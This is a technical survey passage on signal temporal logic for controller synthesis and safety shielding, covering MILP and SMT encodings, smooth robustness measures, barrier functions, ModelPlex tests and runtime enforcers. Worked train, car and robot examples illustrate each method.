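"Always" is an "and" over time steps, and "eventually" is an "or" over time steps, so they use the same constraints as "and" and "or" respectively. Finally, the program sets the truth value of the whole formula to 1. For the train, this forces all six pₜ and at least one qₜ to be 1.

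If the engineer asks for the gentlest possible braking, the solver chooses q₅ = 1 and a steady deceleration of 3.98 m/s². The train then reaches 0.1 m/s after five seconds, at 90.25 m. With brakes limited to 3.9 m/s², the train would still be moving at 0.5 m/s after five seconds, and the solver would prove that the model has no solution, rather than merely fail to find one. This proof requires linear or convex dynamics and predicates, and it covers the train only at whole seconds.

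To maximise the robustness, the program replaces truth values with margins. For "eventually μ ≥ 0", Tumova and colleagues use a number ρ, one binary δₜ per time step and these constraints:

ρ ≥ μₜ for every t
ρ ≤ μₜ + M(1 − δₜ) for every t
δ₀ + δ₁ + … ≥ 1

At least one δₜ is 1, and ρ cannot exceed the margin μₜ at that step. Since ρ must also be at least as large as every other margin, it equals the maximum.

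### Why the binaries are expensive

Solvers use branch and bound. The solver first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1 and solves the resulting linear program, whose optimum bounds how good any solution with binary values can be. It then creates two branches, fixing one variable at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second, and repeats the calculation in each. It can drop a branch whose bound is worse than a solution it already has.

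The large constant weakens these limits. In the train problem, the solver can start with all six qₜ at 1/6, which add up to 1. Even with M = 30, about the smallest value that works here, each constraint then only limits the speed to 25.1 m/s. The first linear program therefore does almost nothing to enforce the deadline, and the solver has to branch. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of binary variables.

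That number grows with the horizon, the number of predicates and the nesting. Consider the earlier requirement that one signal must respond and settle whenever another leaves its range:

G[0,500](|z₂| > 0.5 → F[0,200] G[0,50](z₁ > 1))

With one step per time unit, the first encoding needs 1,753 binary variables. Of these, 751 are for z₁ > 1 and 1,002 are for z₂, which can leave its range on either side. To maximise the robustness, the program has to pick one of 201 moments for each of 501 starting times. With one binary variable per candidate moment, the "eventually" alone needs 100,701.

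Later encodings, including one that Kurtz and Lin published in 2022, use fewer binary variables. An "always" that must hold needs none, since the program can impose all its conditions directly. In the train problem, x ≤ 100 becomes six ordinary constraints. A choice among 201 moments needs only eight binary variables, because eight binary digits can represent 256 options. This reduces the total from 100,701 binary variables to 4,008. Smith and Leahy report that mixed-integer solvers scale poorly despite such improvements.

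### Planning again at every step

Real trains do not follow a five-second plan exactly, so at every step model predictive control applies only the first input of the plan, measures the new state, and solves the problem again from there.

The deadline must stay fixed when the controller replans. If the controller replanned every second and restarted the count for "at rest within five seconds" each time, it could postpone the stop forever. It has to keep the original start time and insert past measurements into the formula as constants, so that each new plan has less time left.

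A requirement with no end time, such as G(x ≤ 100), causes a different problem, because the plan covers only part of the future. Suppose the train is at 50 m and moving at 20 m/s, and the planner plans two seconds ahead and maximizes distance. Two seconds of acceleration take the train to 94 m, which is within the limit, so the planner accelerates. One second later the train is at 71 m and moving at 22 m/s. Even with full braking, it will reach 105 m in another two seconds, so the program has no solution.

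*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) describes how short horizons can lead to short-sighted plans, while long ones take a lot of computation. For a safety requirement, the program can avoid this dilemma by requiring every plan to end in the safe set, here x + v²/10 ≤ 100. If the model is accurate, the rest of the old plan, followed by braking, is then always available as the next plan. This method requires knowing the safe set, or at least a part of it in which a controller can keep the train.

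### A logic solver instead of binaries

An SMT solver, the kind of program that STLmc uses to look for counterexamples, accepts "or" directly and so needs no large constant. Smith and Leahy write the minimum a of two margins a₁ and a₂ as

a ≤ a₁ and a ≤ a₂ and (a = a₁ or a = a₂)

and treat the maximum in the same way. The solver then looks for the plan with the highest robustness.

The method plans for teams of robots on a finite map, represented as a graph whose edges have whole-number travel times. A variable records where each robot is at each time step. A robot at one place must next appear at a reachable place after the travel time between them, and it counts as in transit until then. In one example, a robot with an infrared sensor must spend two time units in a green region within the first five steps, and a robot with a camera must spend at least three time units in a blue region every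 ten steps, for 100 steps. Robustness is the number of spare robots, so a task with a margin of 1 would still succeed with one robot fewer. "Robust" in the title refers to this margin, and the model includes no disturbances.

Smith and Leahy generated 720 random problems and compared the SMT solver Z3 with two mixed-integer solvers, the commercial Gurobi and the open-source SCIP, on a laptop:

| Solver | Found a plan | Proved that none exists | Ran out of time |
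|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 154 | 541 | 25 |
| Z3 | 138 | 541 | 41 |
| SCIP | 102 | 369 | 249 |

Z3 was 50 to 96 per cent faster than SCIP, depending on the team size and the horizon, but Gurobi was faster than Z3. Three-quarters of the problems had no solution, so the benchmark mostly measures how well a solver proves that none exists. Z3 did relatively better as the horizon grew and worse as the team grew. The mixed-integer encoding only counts the robots at each place, whereas the SMT encoding tracks every robot separately.

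To test replanning, Smith and Leahy removed an edge that the plan used, as if a robot had found a blocked corridor during a run, and ran each solver again. Z3 usually needed less than half of its original solving time, because it can reuse much of its earlier reasoning. Gurobi and SCIP had to redo most of the work, and some of their replanning times were extremely long. However, the method requires a finite model, and Smith and Leahy leave other dynamics, such as the train's equations of motion, to future work.

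### Following the gradient

Nonlinear dynamics are difficult for mixed-integer solvers. One alternative is a gradient method, which starts with a guess for the inputs, simulates the trajectory, and calculates how a small change in each input would affect the robustness. It then changes the inputs in the direction that raises it and repeats.

The minimum in the definition of robustness makes gradient-based optimization difficult because it depends only on the worst moment. For the car that approached a lorry with margins of 80, 60, 40, 22, 9 and 1 m, the gradient is zero with respect to the first five margins, an effect researchers call locality. Similarly, the subformula with the smallest margin alone determines the robustness of a conjunction, which they call masking. Where two margins tie for the smallest, the minimum has a kink and therefore no gradient.

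A common remedy is a smooth function that is close to the minimum:

smooth minimum = −(1/k) · log(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₘ))

The number k controls how closely the formula approximates the minimum. For two margins of 1, whose true minimum is 1, the formula gives 1 − (log 2)/k, which is 0.31 for k = 1 and 0.93 for k = 10. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023) prove in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* that the result for m margins is never above the minimum and at most (log m)/k below it. To guarantee an error below 0.1 for an "always" over 100 steps, k must therefore be slightly above 46.

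When the sharpness k is high, the gradient again depends almost entirely on one measurement. For the car with k = 1, the smooth minimum is 0.9997, and the last measurement supplies more than 99.9 per cent of the gradient. With k = 0.1, the last measurement supplies 63 per cent and the one before it 28 per cent, so the gradient gives the optimiser information about more of the drive. But the smooth minimum falls to −3.7, which wrongly indicates that the drive violates the requirement.

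That error is on the safe side, but the corresponding smooth maximum, (1/k) · log(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₘ)), errs in the dangerous direction. Suppose a requirement has two alternatives and the trajectory misses both by 0.5. The true maximum is −0.5, but with k = 1 the formula gives 0.19, so a violating trajectory appears to satisfy the requirement.

An average of the margins with weights e^(k·aᵢ) approximates the largest margin and never exceeds it, so it can safely replace the maximum. With weights e^(−k·aᵢ), the average approximates the smallest margin but never falls below it, so it may overstate the minimum. For margins of 1 and −0.1 with k = 1, it gives 0.17 instead of −0.1. Tumova and colleagues recommend the weighted average for the maximum because it is safe, and add that the minimum works similarly, which, taken literally, would lose the guarantee.

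Welikala and colleagues compare all four combinations, for formulas in which "not" applies only to predicates:

| Smooth minimum | Smooth maximum | Smoothed value | What its sign proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| logarithm | logarithm | may be too high or too low | nothing |
| logarithm | weighted average | never too high | a positive value proves satisfaction |
| weighted average | logarithm | never too low | a negative value proves violation |
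| weighted average | weighted average | may be too high or too low | nothing |

A planner needs the version whose positive values reliably indicate that the trajectory satisfies the formula, while a falsifier needs the version whose negative values reliably indicate a violation. Any of the four can guide a search if an engineer then computes the exact robustness of the finished trajectory, which takes very little time. The choice matters when a program uses the smoothed value as a constraint and nobody checks the result.

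Gradient methods scale to more variables than mixed-integer programming and work with any differentiable model, but they can get stuck in a local optimum, as the falsifier did in the train example. Tumova and colleagues note that these methods need a good initial guess, often one that already satisfies the formula. A failed search does not show whether a solution exists.

### Averages with the right sign

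A plain average of the margins spreads the gradient over the whole trajectory, but it can be positive even if the car broke the rule. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* avoids this by treating satisfied and violated formulas separately. It first scales all margins to between −1 and 1. For "always", if every margin is positive, the score is the geometric mean of (1 + margin), minus 1. If some margins are negative, the score is the average over the whole interval with every positive margin set to zero. "Eventually" uses the same two calculations with the signs reversed.

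Suppose a car spends a quarter of its journey at a margin of 0.1 and the rest at 0.8. The new score is 0.59 for this car and 0.1 for a car that stays at 0.1 throughout, while the standard robustness is 0.1 for both. The new score always has the correct sign, but its size is no longer a guaranteed margin, because a disturbance just above 0.1 would still make the first car break the rule. If that car's smallest margin shrinks from 0.1 to just above zero, its score falls only to 0.55, then jumps to zero when the margin reaches zero. An optimiser that starts from a violating trajectory has to cross this jump.

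Another measure keeps the correct sign and has no jump. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*, use it for planning. For n margins yᵢ joined by "and", it is

(cⁿ + P)^(1/(2n)) − (c + S)^(1/2)

where P is the product of the squared positive parts max(0, yᵢ)², S is the average of the squared negative parts min(0, yᵢ)², and c is a small positive number. If all margins are positive, S is zero and P is not, so the first term exceeds √c while the second equals it. If any margin is negative, P is zero, and the second term is the larger one. The sign is therefore correct for every c, and the function has no kinks.

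### Between the samples

All these planners can miss a violation between time steps, as can monitors that check only the samples. Sampling can also make a plan unnecessarily bad. Uzun and Açıkmeşe point out that a vehicle may meet an "eventually" requirement between two samples, and a planner that checks only the samples will take a detour to meet it again.

Their solution adds variables to the differential equations. For the requirement x ≤ 100, a simple version of the idea adds a variable w that starts at zero and follows

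w′ = max(0, x − 100)².

As long as the train is at or before 100 m, w stays at zero. If the train ever passes that limit, w increases and can never return to zero. The planner therefore only has to require that w is zero at the end of the journey. For "eventually" and "until", similar variables accumulate continuous versions of the products and averages above.

The optimiser handles these variables the same way it handles position and speed, so an engineer can add them to existing trajectory software with few changes. Uzun and Açıkmeşe demonstrate the method on a system with the same equations of motion as the train and on a quadrotor flight. The method's accuracy depends on the numerical integration and the solver's tolerance. For instance, if the solver accepts w = 0.0001 as zero, the train could stand 1 cm past the limit for one second. The method also has the problem of local optima.

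In *Continuous-time control synthesis under nested signal temporal logic specifications*, Yu, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023) also cover the time between samples, but they do it by turning a nested formula into a series of control barrier functions.

### An adversary that returns counterexamples

Every plan so far assumes that the model predicts the motion exactly. Suppose the train, again at 40 m and 20 m/s, has to stop at a platform between 85 and 100 m. The planner chooses a steady braking rate b, but wind and wet rails change the actual rate to b − w, where w is unknown but lies between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s². The train then stops at 40 + 200/(b − w) metres, and the planner must choose b so that this position is on the platform for every possible w.

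Trying every w is impossible, because there are infinitely many. Counterexample-guided synthesis instead alternates between two searches. In *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), the program first checks whether any combination of inputs and disturbances satisfies the formula. It then fixes the inputs and looks for the disturbance that gives the lowest robustness. If that robustness is negative, the disturbance is a counterexample, and the planner has to find new inputs that work against every counterexample so far. For the train, this could take three rounds:

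| Round | Planned braking b | Worst disturbance w | Where the train stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 m/s² | 0.5 | 109.0 m, too far |
| 2 | 4.1 m/s² | −0.5 | 83.5 m, too short |
| 3 | 3.9 m/s² | none breaks the rule | 85.5 to 98.8 m |

The search for the worst disturbance has to be exhaustive. A gradient method that stops at a local optimum could miss a disturbance that makes the plan violate the formula, and the guarantee would fail. The planner's search becomes harder each round because the plan has to satisfy the formula for every counterexample found so far. The rounds may also never end, since each new counterexample may rule out only a small set of plans.

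Vazquez-Chanlatte, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Tunable Reactive Synthesis for Lipschitz-Bounded Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, try to rule out as many plans as possible with each counterexample. They use a known limit on how fast the trajectory changes as the inputs change. In the first round, the train stops 9 m too far. From b = 3.4 upwards, each extra 0.1 m/s² of braking shortens the stopping distance by at most 2.4 m, so every plan from 3.4 to 3.77 must also fail. The program can discard all these plans at once by combining optimisation with SMT solving, so Smith and Leahy's statement that no one had used SMT for STL synthesis is too broad.

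If w could range from −1 to 1, no fixed b would work, because b would have to be at least 4.33 for the train to stop by 100 m in the worst case and at most 3.44 for it to reach the platform in the best case. A driver who adjusted the brake every second according to the train's position and speed could still stop at the platform. So what a program can achieve depends on how much it learns about the disturbance before it has to act. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define a hierarchy of problems that differ in this respect and build a strategy tree that represents the system's interaction with its environment.

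Even such a tree is weaker than a GR(1) strategy. It covers a fixed number of steps from one starting state, whereas a GR(1) strategy gives an action for every state in the winning region and can run forever. A finite plan can guarantee a robot's next few visits to its charger, but not that the robot will keep returning forever. Replanning before the plan ends helps only if the next problem still has a solution, and the train that accelerated at 50 m shows that it may not. The advantage over GR(1) is not having to divide the state space into cells.

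As with GR(1), the computed plan promises nothing once the environment breaks an assumption, here that the disturbance stays within its interval.

### Learning from an STL reward

None of these programs can predict the effect of an input without a model. Reinforcement learning needs only trial runs, and the robustness could serve as the reward, but standard learning algorithms assume the Markov property: the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Whether an STL formula is satisfied can also depend on earlier states. For example, if a robot arm must return to the centre within 30 steps of touching a target, it may be on time or late at a given position, depending on when it touched the target.

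The agent could receive its whole history as part of the state, but over 500 steps this turns one signal into 500 inputs. Bozkurt and colleagues instead use a reward machine, a small program that runs alongside the environment, records only what matters for the formula and gives the agent its reward. They build it from a timed automaton that starts a clock whenever a new deadline begins. The machine's memory is a list of these clocks and the agent's progress on each requirement. The agent receives this memory as part of its state, so the reward no longer depends on anything hidden.

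In one example, the agent has to reach the region from 3 to 5 and then return within one time unit whenever it leaves. The reward is 0.1 per step while the agent meets these requirements. Near the edge of the region, the machine counts the agent as partly outside, which gives the learner a gradual signal. At position 3.1, the machine counts the agent as 60 per cent inside and opens a new entry for the possible departure, with its clock at zero, and the reward drops to 0.08. If the agent is clearly back inside within one time unit, the reward for that entry is restored. In the example, the agent takes 1.2 time units to return, so part of the reward is permanently lost.

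Bozkurt and colleagues compared this method with agents that received the last 5, 50 or 500 observations and with a recurrent network, which learns what to remember. These agents received the robustness from a monitor as their reward. All of them trained for 400,000 steps in five simulated environments, including a cart with a pole and several robot arms. In the easier task, the agent had to go above 3, then below −3, while always staying between −6 and 6. In the harder one, it also had to return to the range from −2 to 2 within 30 steps of each visit.

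On the easier task, the reward machine quickly led to policies that satisfied the formula in every test run. It had the highest success rate in four environments, but the other methods were competitive in the fifth, a robot arm called Fetch. On the harder task, the other methods did much worse, but the reward machine still reached perfect or nearly perfect success rates. A version without the gradual signal succeeded about as often, but usually with smaller margins. The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the memory, because the competing agents also had a different reward.

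Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 if its expected return, the discounted sum of its rewards, is exactly 1. The theorem doesn't cover a return of 0.99, and many good policies can't reach 1 because the steps before a task is complete earn less than the full reward. For the part of the task that asks only for the two visits in order, a policy that always needs 50 steps has a return of at most 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, with the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, even if it never fails. The experiments also departed from the proof's reward scheme, which discounts more slowly while a task is incomplete.

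Average robustness is even less informative. A policy with a margin of 10 in 60 per cent of runs and −1 in the rest averages 5.6, while one that always succeeds with a margin of 1 averages 1. Maximising the average would select the first policy, which breaks the rule in 40 per cent of runs. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of success. They tested each policy in 100 runs at a time, and even 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent.

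## Filtering an agent's actions over continuous states

Test runs cannot rule out rare failures, so a safety-critical agent also needs a check on every action. This check is a table look-up when the states form a grid, but over continuous states it is calculated from the measured state and the proposed action.

Different ways of setting up this calculation can give different answers in the same state. Suppose the train that must stop by 100 m is at 50 m and moving at 20 m/s, and the agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the next second. The train needs 40 m to stop, so it has 10 m to spare. After a second of acceleration, it could not stop before 119.4 m.

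### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is non-negative in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter accepts an input only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Far from the edge of the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. If the condition holds at every moment, h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative.

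For the train, a natural choice for h is the distance to spare:

h = e − x − v²/(2B)

Since x′ = v and v′ = a, its rate of change is −v − va/B. With γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes

a ≤ B(h/v − 1)

At 50 m and 20 m/s, h is 10 and the limit is 5·(10/20 − 1) = −2.5, so the train has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more.

The filter then finds the permitted input closest to the agent's proposal by minimising (a − a_agent)² subject to the barrier condition and the motor and brake limits. Here the answer is a = −2.5. If the agent had proposed braking at 3 m/s², the filter would have left the proposal unchanged. The same approach works for any system of the form x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, because the barrier condition is then linear in the input u. The result is a small quadratic program, which an on-board computer can solve at every control step. Ames and colleagues set out this combination of barrier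 conditions and quadratic programming in a 2017 article.

The constant γ determines how early the filter intervenes, but it does not change the safe set. With γ = 0.5, the train in the example would have to brake at 3.75 m/s², and with γ = 2 it could continue at a steady speed.

### Four ways to lose the guarantee

The function h must account for the machine's momentum. The simpler choice h = 100 − x is non-negative exactly where the train obeys the rule, but its rate of change is −v, which the acceleration does not affect. At 61 m and 20 m/s, the condition v ≤ h holds (20 ≤ 39), so the filter accepts every action, although the train can no longer stop in time. The better function includes the stopping distance, as does the loop invariant in the dL proof. Finding a barrier function for a new machine is therefore about as hard as finding a loop invariant.

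The actuators must also be strong enough. In the safe set, full braking at 5 m/s² always satisfies the train's condition, because it keeps h constant. If rain limits braking to 4 m/s², h falls at 0.2v metres per second even under full braking, so no available input satisfies the condition at the edge of the safe set.

Two barrier functions can conflict even if each works alone. Suppose a second train is approaching from behind, and a barrier function for the gap between the trains limits braking to 1 m/s². The first function requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution. The engineer needs to design a single function for both requirements or decide which one to give up.

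The fourth problem is that the barrier condition has to hold continuously, but a computer usually picks an input once per cycle and keeps it until the next. At 32 m and 20 m/s, h is 28, so the filter permits the full acceleration of 2 m/s². After one second the train is at 53 m and moving at 22 m/s, and it will stop at 101.4 m. Reducing γ does not always help. A train standing at exactly 100 m has v = 0, so dh/dt is zero for every acceleration and the filter permits them all. After one second of full acceleration, this train is at 101 m and will also stop at 101.4 m.

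With γ = 1, the overshoot is at most (1 + A/B)·AT²/2, which is 1.4 m for a 1 s cycle and 1.4 cm for a 0.1 s cycle. The engineer can set the filter's target point earlier by that distance and have the filter apply full braking whenever no input satisfies the condition.

### Deadlines as shrinking sets

An ordinary barrier function keeps a system inside a fixed set, which is enough for "always" but not for "eventually". Lindemann and Dimarogonas extended the method to STL tasks in 2019 by letting the function depend on time. For a robot that must reach a charger within a minute, the permitted set could be a circle that shrinks to cover only the charger by the deadline, so a robot that stays inside it arrives on time. The condition is the same as before, except that dh/dt now includes the shrinking of the set.

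Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use such functions to make a learning agent meet deadlines during training. The reward covers only the agent's main job, such as monitoring an area, and the filter takes care of the STL tasks. For a single target, their barrier function is the time to spare:

b = τ − (distance + w·τ)/(u_max − d_max)

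Here τ is the time left, w is the target's top speed, u_max is the robot's top speed, and d_max is the strongest disturbance. Suppose a charger is 30 m away and moves at up to 0.2 m/s. The robot can move at 1.2 m/s, a disturbance can slow it by up to 0.2 m/s, and 60 seconds remain. In the worst case, the robot has to cover 30 + 12 = 42 m at 1 m/s, so it has 18 seconds to spare.

If the robot stays still while the charger drives away at full speed, the spare time shrinks by one second per second. With γ = 0.1 per second, the filter allows this until 10 seconds are left. Then it starts to push the robot towards the charger.

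Several tasks must be planned together. Suppose a robot with a speed of 1 m/s must visit a charger 40 m to its left within 50 seconds and a target 40 m to its right within 60 seconds. Each task alone would leave 10 or 20 seconds to spare, but visiting both places takes at least 120 seconds. Yüksel and colleagues therefore first choose an order for the tasks, then subtract the travel time between targets from the spare time of each later task. If the robot visits the charger first, the spare time for the target on the right is 60 − 40 − 80 = −60 seconds, so the conflict is clear before the robot sets off. Each training episode starts from a state for which the program has found a feasible order, and the filter enforces the task with the least time to spare.

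The quadratic program also contains a heavily penalised slack variable ε, which relaxes the barrier condition when the robot cannot move fast enough to satisfy it. Yüksel and colleagues prove that b then never falls below −ε/γ, so a task is late by at most ε/γ time steps. However, the optimisation determines ε, and the theorem gives no upper limit for it.

Two simulations tested the method, each with episodes of 300 steps. In the first, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, and it met this requirement 99.56 per cent of the time during training. In the second, it had to visit a moving charger regularly and stay for 10 steps at each of two randomly moving targets, within set time windows. It met these requirements 95.2 per cent of the time, and most of the failures were late arrivals. In both simulations, the robot earned less reward than an unconstrained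 one because it had to keep leaving the area it was monitoring.

These figures fall short of the paper's claim that the framework ensures satisfaction throughout learning, though a late arrival at a charger may be harmless. The simulated robot can also change direction instantly, unlike a train or a car. Yüksel and colleagues leave a full analysis of machines with momentum to future work. They call the learning "model-free", but the filter needs the equations of motion and limits on every speed and disturbance.

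### Tests taken from a proof

In the dL model of the train, a guard permits acceleration only if the train could accelerate for a whole cycle and still stop by e. This guard can serve directly as a run-time test. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives such tests from a dL model and proves that they match the model.

At 50 m and 20 m/s, the test rejects the agent's proposal. The only other command in the model is full braking at 5 m/s², twice the 2.5 m/s² that the barrier function requires. The difference comes from the controller that the engineer modelled, which has only two commands. Suppose the engineer instead proves a model in which the controller may choose any acceleration a between −B and A. As long as the train does not stop within the cycle, the guard becomes

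x + vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B) ≤ e

and braking at 2.34 m/s² is enough. That is even gentler than the barrier function's answer, because the guard calculates exactly where the train will be after one second instead of limiting how fast h may fall now. The guard also takes the length of the cycle into account. At 32 m, where the barrier filter permitted an acceleration that took the train too far, the left side is 101.4, so the test rejects it.

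ModelPlex also produces a test of the model, which checks whether each new measurement could have followed from the previous one under that model. Suppose a train at 55 m and 20 m/s applies full braking. The model predicts that after one second it will be at 72.5 m and moving at 15 m/s. If rain reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the sensors will instead report 73 m and 16 m/s. This state would still pass a check of the safe set, since 73 + 16²/10 is only 98.6. The model test detects the mismatch after one second, but that is too late to keep the train from stopping at 105 m. In practice, the test also needs some tolerance for sensor errors, and the proof then has to cover every deviation within that tolerance.

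Fulton and Platzer applied both tests to reinforcement learning in 2018. While the measurements match the model, the agent may choose only actions that pass the controller test, during and after training. When they don't match, the agent may try any action, because the proof no longer establishes which ones are safe. This resembles the paradise state of a finite shield, where filtering also stops once the model turns out to be wrong. Feng and colleagues avoid some of these mismatches by updating the model's parameters during the run.

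### Fixing the predicates first and the numbers second

A designer may prefer to write temporal requirements and have a program derive the test from them. The finite games described at the beginning can handle real numbers if the program treats each arithmetic condition as a true-or-false variable. However, some combinations of truth values are impossible, and the program has to exclude them.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) give an engine-controller example in *Shield Synthesis for Real*. The relative error μ of the air-fuel ratio must satisfy |μ| < 0.2 in power mode and |μ| < 0.02 after the engine has returned to normal mode. Suppose μ is 0.3 in normal mode, so both inequalities are false. A purely Boolean shield changes as few truth values as possible, so it makes the second inequality true and leaves the first false, which is impossible because any μ that satisfies the second also satisfies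 the first.

Wu and colleagues rule out such combinations before they solve the game. At run time, their shield first determines the truth values, then solves a linear program to find real numbers that match them. Many numbers usually qualify, so the program picks one close to the average of the last few values, which keeps the signal from jumping. In tests with 13 sets of requirements for cars, drones, a water tank and other systems, building a shield took at most 1.15 seconds and each correction less than half a millisecond.

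These shields are fast partly because they contain no model of the machine. They correct only the output signal. In the engine example, μ describes the actual mixture, so replacing 0.3 with 0.01 does not improve the mixture itself. Wu and colleagues explain that the aim is to protect other components that use the signal. Such a shield could keep a brake command within limits, but it could not determine when the train has to start braking.

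### Games over arithmetic conditions

LTL modulo theories is a version of LTL whose propositions can be arithmetic conditions on numbers. The "theory" defines the kind of number and the operations allowed. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, use this example, in which the environment picks a whole number x at each step and the controller replies with a whole number y:

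G((x < 2 → X(y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x))

There are infinitely many choices for x and y, but only three conditions matter: x < 2, y > 1 and y < x. A solver works out which combinations the controller can achieve for each x:

| Environment's choice | Combinations available to the controller |
|---|---|
| x < 2 | y > 1 and y ≥ x; y ≤ 1 and y < x; y ≤ 1 and y ≥ x |
| x = 2 | y > 1 and y ≥ x; y ≤ 1 and y < x |
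| x > 2 | y > 1 and y < x; y > 1 and y ≥ x; y ≤ 1 and y < x |

This turns the infinite game into a finite one that an ordinary LTL program can solve. In the finite game, the environment has three moves and the controller has two or three replies to each. The finite game has a winning controller exactly when the original one does, so the reduction does not create spurious failures, as a grid can.

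In this example, the environment wins by choosing 1 and then 2. The first choice forces the next y to be greater than 1, the second forces it to be less than 2, and no whole number is both. If y could be any real number, a controller that always chose 1.5 would win.

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) builds shields from such games. At each step, the shield looks up the table row for the current x and determines which combination the agent's y produces. If the game permits that combination, the shield leaves y unchanged. Otherwise, a solver looks for another y, preferably close to the agent's, that produces a permitted combination.

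The shield can use either a single winning strategy or the whole winning region. A single strategy is faster to compute, but it fixes one combination at each step, so the shield also rejects harmless proposals that produce a different one. The agent still has some freedom, because many numbers produce the same combination. The winning region permits more proposals, but Rodríguez and colleagues note that computing it takes longer and may not finish.

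The table can take a lot of computation to build. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ combinations of truth values. Each row contains a set of these combinations, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible rows, which is 256 for three conditions and more than four billion for five. Only a few of them correspond to an actual x. A common shortcut is to omit any row that gives the controller all the options of another row and more. In the example, the program can omit x > 2 because x = 2 is harder for the controller. The shortcut never changes whether a controller exists, but it makes a shield stricter because the shield treats easy situations as hard ones.

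### Checking that a safe action always exists

Nothing in the formula above connects one x to the next. In a physical system, the next position depends on the present position and the action. An operator for "the previous value" would express this, but then the check for a winning controller might never finish. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the operator when the present state and the action fully determine the next state. A condition on the next state then becomes a condition on the present action. For the train with a one-second cycle, "the next state is in the safe set" becomes

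x + v + a/2 + (v + a)²/10 ≤ 100

The method therefore assumes that there are no disturbances, at least in the part of the motion that matters for safety.

Before the agent starts, a program checks that a safe action exists for every observation and every state of the shield's memory. For the train, this check would fail until the designer added the assumption that the train starts in the safe set. The check would then succeed, but it would not have computed the safe set.

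Kim and colleagues applied the method to a wheeled robot that navigates among unknown obstacles using lidar, which measures distances along a fixed number of beams. In each step, the robot turns by some angle and then moves some distance. One rule forbids turning right if any beam shows an obstacle closer than a threshold calculated for that beam. Another limits forward motion to the free distance ahead after the turn. The robot has no momentum, so it can avoid a collision by standing still.

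That makes collision avoidance easy to guarantee, but the robot may get stuck. Kim and colleagues therefore added a rule that forbids repeating a recent action in the same place. The shield compares positions and actions by rounding them to a grid, so this method also relies partly on a grid.

The new rule can leave the robot without any permitted action. With 3 cells for actions and a memory of 100 steps, this happened in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 cells and the same memory, it happened in none of the 500, but the check found that it still could.

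In the navigation tests, each agent made 500 runs. Four trained agents had collisions in 1 to 4 per cent of their runs without a shield and in none with it. A fifth agent, which received no lidar data, had collisions in 78 per cent of its runs:

| Shield for the agent without lidar data | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22% | 78% |
| collision rules | 40% | 0% |
| collision and repetition rules | 47% | 1% |
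| the same, choosing the safe turn nearest to the agent's own | 69% | 1% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to the lidar's limited view and write that more beams would prevent them. The proof covers only obstacles that the beams detect. In their comparison of shielding methods, they also list their own as unable to run in real time.

### Changing commands between samples

The filters described so far act only when the agent proposes an action. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer that can also act between proposals. The designer writes the requirement as a hybrid automaton with an additional failure mode, and the enforcer must keep the system out of that mode. The enforcer can suppress a command, delay it until the automaton permits it, or insert its own at any moment. It must pass on every command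 that the automaton permits and cannot take back a command it has already sent.

In their example, a car follows another that drives at a constant 50 km/h, and it must stay more than 10 m behind. The car starts 95 m behind at 10 m/s, and a faulty controller sends one command per second:

| Time | Distance | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 98.9 m | holds back the command "accelerate", which the automaton permits only above 100 m |
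| 1.29 s | 100 m | sends the delayed command |
| 5.22 s | 100 m | inserts "cruise" as the distance falls below 100 m |
| 9 s | 79.2 m | suppresses another "accelerate" |
| 10.67 s | 70 m | inserts "decelerate" |

Without the enforcer, the distance would fall below 10 m. The enforcer needed 4.67 ms per command on average, but this figure comes from a single 15-second simulation. The simulation also shows that an overly strict automaton can hold back harmless commands. After one second, the car is almost 100 m behind the car in front and moving more slowly, so accelerating would be harmless. The enforcer still holds the command back because the designer set a 100 m threshold, which is much stricter than the actual requirement.

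Enforcement is possible only if there is always a way to avoid the failure mode. Sarwar and colleagues therefore require that the automaton have, in every permitted state, a command that leads to another permitted state. As printed, this condition is too weak, because "continue as before" counts as a command, is available everywhere and changes nothing, so every automaton satisfies it. Excluding that command would not be enough. Suppose an automaton for the train permits both accelerating and braking wherever x ≤ 100. A train at 100 m and 15 m/s can switch to braking and still be in a permitted state at that instant, but it passes the limit a moment later. The condition would have to require a command after which the system can stay safe as time passes. In effect, the designer has to write the safe set into the mode invariants.

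The enforcer also has to calculate how the system will move until the next command. Sarwar and colleagues restrict the framework to classes of hybrid automata for which this problem is decidable, such as timed and initialised rectangular automata. Their own car, like the train, belongs to neither class. The calculation is still easy because the enforcer follows only one trajectory from a measured state and the equations have a simple solution.

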